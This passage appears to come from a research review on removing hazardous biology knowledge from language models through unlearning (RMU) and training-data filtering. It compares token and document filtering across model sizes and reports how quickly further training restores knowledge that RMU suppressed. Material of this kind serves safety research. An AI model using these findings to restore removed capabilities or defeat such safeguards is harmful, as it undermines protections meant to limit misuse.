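The models did represent the subjects differently, since a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from a model's activations more than 85% of the time. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) also found traces of subject areas in activations, again mainly in models with up to 7 billion parameters. So at these sizes, subjects differ in the pattern of activity across many neurons, not in which neurons are active. A method that works on directions, such as CIR, might still separate the subjects.

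When Armstrong and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, about 1% of neurons were highly selective. Switching off the neurons most selective for one language or for code raised the model's loss on that type of text by an average of 1.8 in the smallest model, 2.2 in the middle one and 3.4 in the largest, with almost no effect on the other three types. The researchers suggest that languages separate because they use different words, while texts on biology and physics share most of their words.

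This adds to the doubt that Shilov and colleagues' leakage results for Spanish would hold for biology. However, the three models come from different developers, so size may not explain the trend in languages. Armstrong and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activity over all the words in a question, which could hide a neuron that responds only to a few biomedical terms. Their preprint is unfinished in places, and one reference is still a placeholder.

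Even clearly separated neurons can have more than one use. Switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. This may help explain why Mistral-7B lost nearly all its mathematical ability when Zhu and colleagues used the expert cybersecurity set.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied abilities instead of academic subjects, in much larger models. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, then measured how much these sets overlapped. They also disrupted each set and measured the effect on other tasks.

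| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio of overlaps | Ratio of accuracy losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small, 24B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 12.4% | 2.6% | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2, 32B | 13.9% | 2.3% | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 14.2% | 3.5% | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-Large, 123B | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 | 8.5 |

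A higher ratio of overlaps means more separation, and the ratio shows no trend with model size. It fell from the smaller to the larger Qwen model and rose from the smaller to the larger Mistral model. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a lower ratio of 2.7, and almost all of its separation was between language neurons and the rest. Han and colleagues attribute the low ratio to the model's inability to do the reasoning tasks. Separation may therefore appear as a model acquires an ability and then change little as models get larger, but the difference between models of 124 million and 24 billion parameters could have many other explanations.

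The separation is also limited to the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues included the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the average ratio of overlaps fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Some of that drop is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets. But unlearning usually changes far more than 0.1% of a model's neurons, so it likely affects many neurons that several abilities share.

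Researchers have also studied whether larger networks forget less when they train on something new, which is similar to losing benign knowledge during unlearning. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence as nuanced. One earlier study found that size helped only pretrained networks, and another found that the benefit disappeared with longer training. Unlearning starts from a pretrained model and is usually brief, so larger models might lose less benign knowledge.

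### More specialised neurons, but a smaller share

The best-controlled evidence on size comes from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models, meaning that a neuron in one model and a neuron in another are each other's closest match in when they respond. In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of recurring neurons followed a power law:

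number of recurring neurons = c × Nᵃ

N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant, and the exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If a is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring neurons (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so their share of all neurons falls by about 60%.

Dravid and colleagues studied what these neurons respond to in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same mixture and amount of text. In larger models, the recurring neurons were more selective and responded more to code and mathematics. The remaining neurons stayed unselective, and their preferences for different kinds of text hardly changed. Larger models therefore contain both more specialised neurons and a growing majority that mix many features.

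One specialised neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model identified JavaScript almost perfectly in a collection of code in several programming languages. But JavaScript has distinctive symbols and keywords, which probably make it easier to identify than hazardous virology.

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a theoretical model in which a network has limited capacity. They rank features by how much each one helps the network predict its data, and assume that the most useful features get their own neurons while the rest share. The number of features with their own neurons then follows the same power law. Their language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent a of 0.6, the largest model, which has 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, would have separate neurons for only about ten times as many features (50^0.6 ≈ 10).

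Specialist virology is rare in most training text, so it is probably far down that ranking, well below the basic concepts of biology. By this account, as models get larger, basic biology would have its own neurons well before hazardous details did. An unlearning method could then leave the basic biology neurons alone, but disrupting neurons that represent both hazardous details and other things would still damage whatever else they represent.

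## Filtering medical text at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

A developer can also keep a model from learning a field by filtering that field out of the training text. Filtering is a useful comparison for unlearning because a model cannot retain anything from text it was never trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text from the training data of models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They aimed to minimize the models' knowledge of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, which served as the adjacent field.

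Filtering put larger models further behind ordinary ones in medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most thorough method left the model no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Rathi and Radford give no figures for the loss in non-medical subjects at smaller sizes, so their trend doesn't show that filtering becomes more selective as models grow.

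### Filtering whole documents or single words

The models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. The classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical, so the filter also removed a lot of non-medical text. It still let some medical text through, because only about 23% of pages had no medical words.

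Token filtering keeps the page and targets only the medical words. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and drove home", and the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" as medical. With loss masking, the model receives the whole sentence, but training ignores its predictions of those three words. It could still learn a little about catheters, because the words help it predict what comes next. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the marked words, so the model never receives them, but it has to learn from sentences with gaps.

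Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's activations into features that people can describe. They used language models to describe the features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly to it, or if it was next to a medical token and at least one feature responded. They then used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier that needs little compute. It reads the text on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security.

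The definition of medicine used for filtering includes virology, immunology and human physiology, but excludes epidemiology, public health and non-medical genetics. Virology is therefore part of the knowledge to be removed, whereas in the WMDP experiments introductory virology was the knowledge most in need of protection. These models were supposed to retain knowledge of non-medical biology, which is probably easier to separate from the knowledge being removed.

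In experiments on models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied how readily each classifier flagged text, so that the filters removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced performance in medicine equally, the model with token filtering was better at biology. This shows that more precise filtering protects adjacent knowledge at this model size, but Rathi and Radford did not repeat the comparison at other sizes.

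### What the slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Let C_f be the computing power used to train a filtered model, and C_b the amount an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = C_f / C_b

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medicine was over 7,000 for token removal and around 30 for document filtering. Shilov and colleagues express the same comparison as a percentage, the compute penalty. A slowdown of 30 is a penalty of about 97%, and one of 7,000 is 99.99%. The weak filter in their Wikipedia experiment had a penalty of 95% on biology, or a slowdown of 20.

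A slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the filtered model would catch up after 7,000 times as much training on filtered text. It would need even more, because filtered models also improve more slowly at medicine as computing power increases. Suppose the loss on medical text falls as C^(−α) for ordinary models and as C^(−β) for filtered ones, with β smaller than α. The slowdown then grows with computing power as:

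slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, for example, the slowdown would grow with the square root of computing power. If the two exponents differ at all, the slowdown keeps growing as long as the curves hold.

Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 30 times as much text, so its training took about 900 times as much computation. The trend therefore reflects more text as well as larger models.

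It also means that an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the largest model's computing power would be smaller than any in the stated range. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to rely on extending the curve for ordinary models below that range, unless Rathi and Radford included a 13-million-parameter model listed among their settings. The exact number is less certain than the gap between token removal and document filtering.

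### Why the trend is about the target

A filtered model's slowdown is measured relative to an ordinary model, so it can grow because the ordinary model learns more. The GRAM researchers explained the same trend in their own filtered models by saying that a large model learns more from a field's text and so loses more without it.

On this account, the slowdown can rise with model size even if larger models don't store medicine and biology more separately, because a filtered model has little medicine to store. The trend shows that withholding a field's text affects a larger model's knowledge of that field more than a smaller model's. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the result as a larger reduction in the forget domain for larger models.

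A second experiment with medical text, in *DETER* (2026), had a similar result. It compared token filtering with a method that trains against medical text instead of leaving it out. Filtering caught up with this method earlier in a model with 1.03 billion parameters than in one with 521 million. This result also concerns how well a method keeps out medical knowledge, and it covers only two model sizes.

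### The loss in biology and other subjects

To measure benign loss, Rathi and Radford tested how well the models predicted papers in biology and in other subjects such as physics and philosophy. They plot the results for each model size but give no numbers and don't conclude whether the loss grows or shrinks with size. They mention a change of slope only for medicine. If filtering left the slopes for biology and the other subjects unchanged, the benign slowdown would be the same at every size, but they don't say whether it did.

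These tests may also miss some of the lost biology knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the test papers with the same labelling method they used to train the filter. If that method wrongly labels some basic cell biology as medical, the filter removes it from the training text and this cleaning removes it from the biology test. The model would lose that knowledge with no effect on its biology score.

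Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but only the 1.8-billion-parameter models could answer them well enough for a useful comparison. After extra training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not affect scores in other sciences or non-science subjects. Models trained with document filtering scored about as well on the subjects to be kept, but retained more medical knowledge.

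The biology loss is small enough that Rathi and Radford report "no noticeable degradation" on the retained subjects, although they note the slight drop when describing the chart. Even their largest model is small by current standards and has much less biology knowledge to lose than a model a company would release. The smaller models have no usable MMLU scores, so MMLU can't be used to tell whether the loss changes with model size.

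Free-form answers show more clearly what the models lost. Rathi and Radford asked common health questions and had another language model judge the replies. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the ordinary model answered contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering made answers at least 10 times less likely to be correct, or 20 times by another figure in the paper. Filtering reduced quality only very slightly on ordinary requests.

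Another kind of benign loss appeared when the models were trained to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with document filtering refused non-medical requests almost as often as medical ones, a difficulty in training that would not show up in benchmark scores. The model with token removal learned the distinction well and refused medical questions twice as often as the ordinary model did.

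But token filtering also made models worse at distinguishing between medical topics. At 61 million parameters, filtered models were much worse than ordinary ones at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Someone who filtered out all of virology might therefore struggle to teach the model afterwards which virology questions are dangerous and which are harmless. Rathi and Radford did not test whether this improves in larger models, but they found that larger filtered models were better at telling medical text from everything else.

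### Whether larger models can tolerate a cruder filter

Rathi and Radford also suggest why size might reduce benign loss. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the text that resembles it. A larger model learns more from each example than a smaller one, so it may still learn biology from the pages that remain.

In tests of loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering more tokens gave a better combination of high loss on medicine and low loss elsewhere once the models were large enough. However, aggressive filters made the models worse at everything, including the subjects to be kept. Developers would thus have to train a larger, more expensive model to get back to the same performance on those subjects, even if the final model is more selective.

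The benefit might not last at the largest sizes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the amount of training text could grow with the model. A developer with more computing power than good text can't replace the pages a filter removes, so each lost page matters more, and the benign loss from filtering could grow with model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) argues that filters which help small models may hold back larger ones when data is scarce. Mohri studied filters for low-quality text, not hazardous text, but a shortage of replacement pages would be a problem in either case.

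### RMU on the same models

Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to ordinary models of the same sizes, with medical papers as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. They used the same architecture, training recipe, target length and retain weight at every size, so this series could have been a much better test of how collateral loss varies with size than Li and colleagues' three separately tuned models.

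Rathi and Radford report RMU's effect only on medical text and give no results for biology or other subjects at any model size. Old books contain little modern biology, so the retain set would not have protected that knowledge well, and the loss may have been considerable.

The researchers did measure how durable the removal was. They trained the models further on medical text and recorded how much each one needed to predict such text as well as the ordinary model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, the one with loss masking 3 times as much, and the one with token removal 13 times as much.

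With every method, larger models needed less further training relative to the computing power used in their original training. This is expected, because larger models learn faster and their original training used far more computing power. The filtered models had to learn most of their medicine from the further training, so their results roughly indicate how fast a model of each size learns it. The relative amount of further training needed fell more steeply with size for the RMU models than for the filtered models, which suggests that the larger RMU models still contained more medical knowledge, or that further training could restore it more easily.

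The model's loss immediately after RMU did not indicate this. In one example, its loss on medical text was 10.7, about three times that of a model with token removal. The vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 11.5 (the natural logarithm of 100,000). RMU had therefore made the model almost unable to predict any word in a medical text, even ordinary English words, and it did much worse than a model that simply knew no medicine would. Most of the loss disappeared within the first few steps of further training, while the filtered models improved gradually.

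If RMU mostly suppresses a large model's medical knowledge rather than removing it, that may explain both why the model loses little biology knowledge and why its medical knowledge comes back quickly. A comparison based only on test scores straight after unlearning could then rank the largest model's removal as the most targeted, when RMU had in fact removed the least from that model. Krishnan and colleagues' larger models also kept more of the knowledge they seemed to have forgotten.

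This is only a possibility, because nobody measured benign loss and durability together in these runs. There is also a simpler explanation for some of the trend. RMU used about 8 million tokens at every size, which is 0.7% of the smallest model's original training text but only 0.02% of the largest model's, while filtering applied throughout training at every size. However, the loss on medical text had levelled off well before RMU finished, so more steps might not have made much difference.

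### Hazardous biology at 6.9 billion parameters

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to hazardous biology rather than medicine, and used larger models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The model trained without filtering scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, high enough for a drop to be visible.

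O'Brien and colleagues' simplest filter used a list of keywords that a language model had drawn from WMDP's biology forget set. It removed any document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A gentler version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only 5.0%. So nearly half of the documents that the keyword filter removed from that phase were harmless according to the classifier. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other flagged documents that had passed the check, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

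The filtered models did poorly on hazardous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted further training on hazardous text for more than ten times as long as models protected after training. A filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

This is better evidence about hazardous knowledge than the medical experiments, but it can't show a trend with size because all the models are the same size. The measure of general ability is an average over four benchmarks, which EleutherAI's blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, lists as MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The last three test everyday reasoning or predicting words in ordinary text, so this average is even less sensitive to a loss of virology knowledge than the MMLU average alone.

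### From medicine to weapons knowledge

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Medicine is a broad field with its own vocabulary and large amounts of text, whereas the part of virology that could help someone build a weapon is much narrower and less distinctive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *DETER* likewise warns that its medical results don't establish that the same trends hold for hazardous abilities.

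A narrower target would also be harder to label. The medical classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels contained mistakes too. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. A classifier that had to separate hazardous from introductory virology would probably make more mistakes, both leaving in dangerous text and removing the adjacent knowledge that the filter was meant to spare.

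Rathi and Radford also labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, an advantage that a company training the most capable model in existence would not have. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might reverse at some point, if very large models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They tested models only up to 1.8 billion parameters, so their results can't show where that would happen.

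Another open question, listed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), is whether filtering text from one field harms a model's knowledge of another. Someone could partly answer this by measuring how much biology Rathi and Radford's models know after filtering and after RMU, at every size, and comparing models with the same level of medical knowledge.
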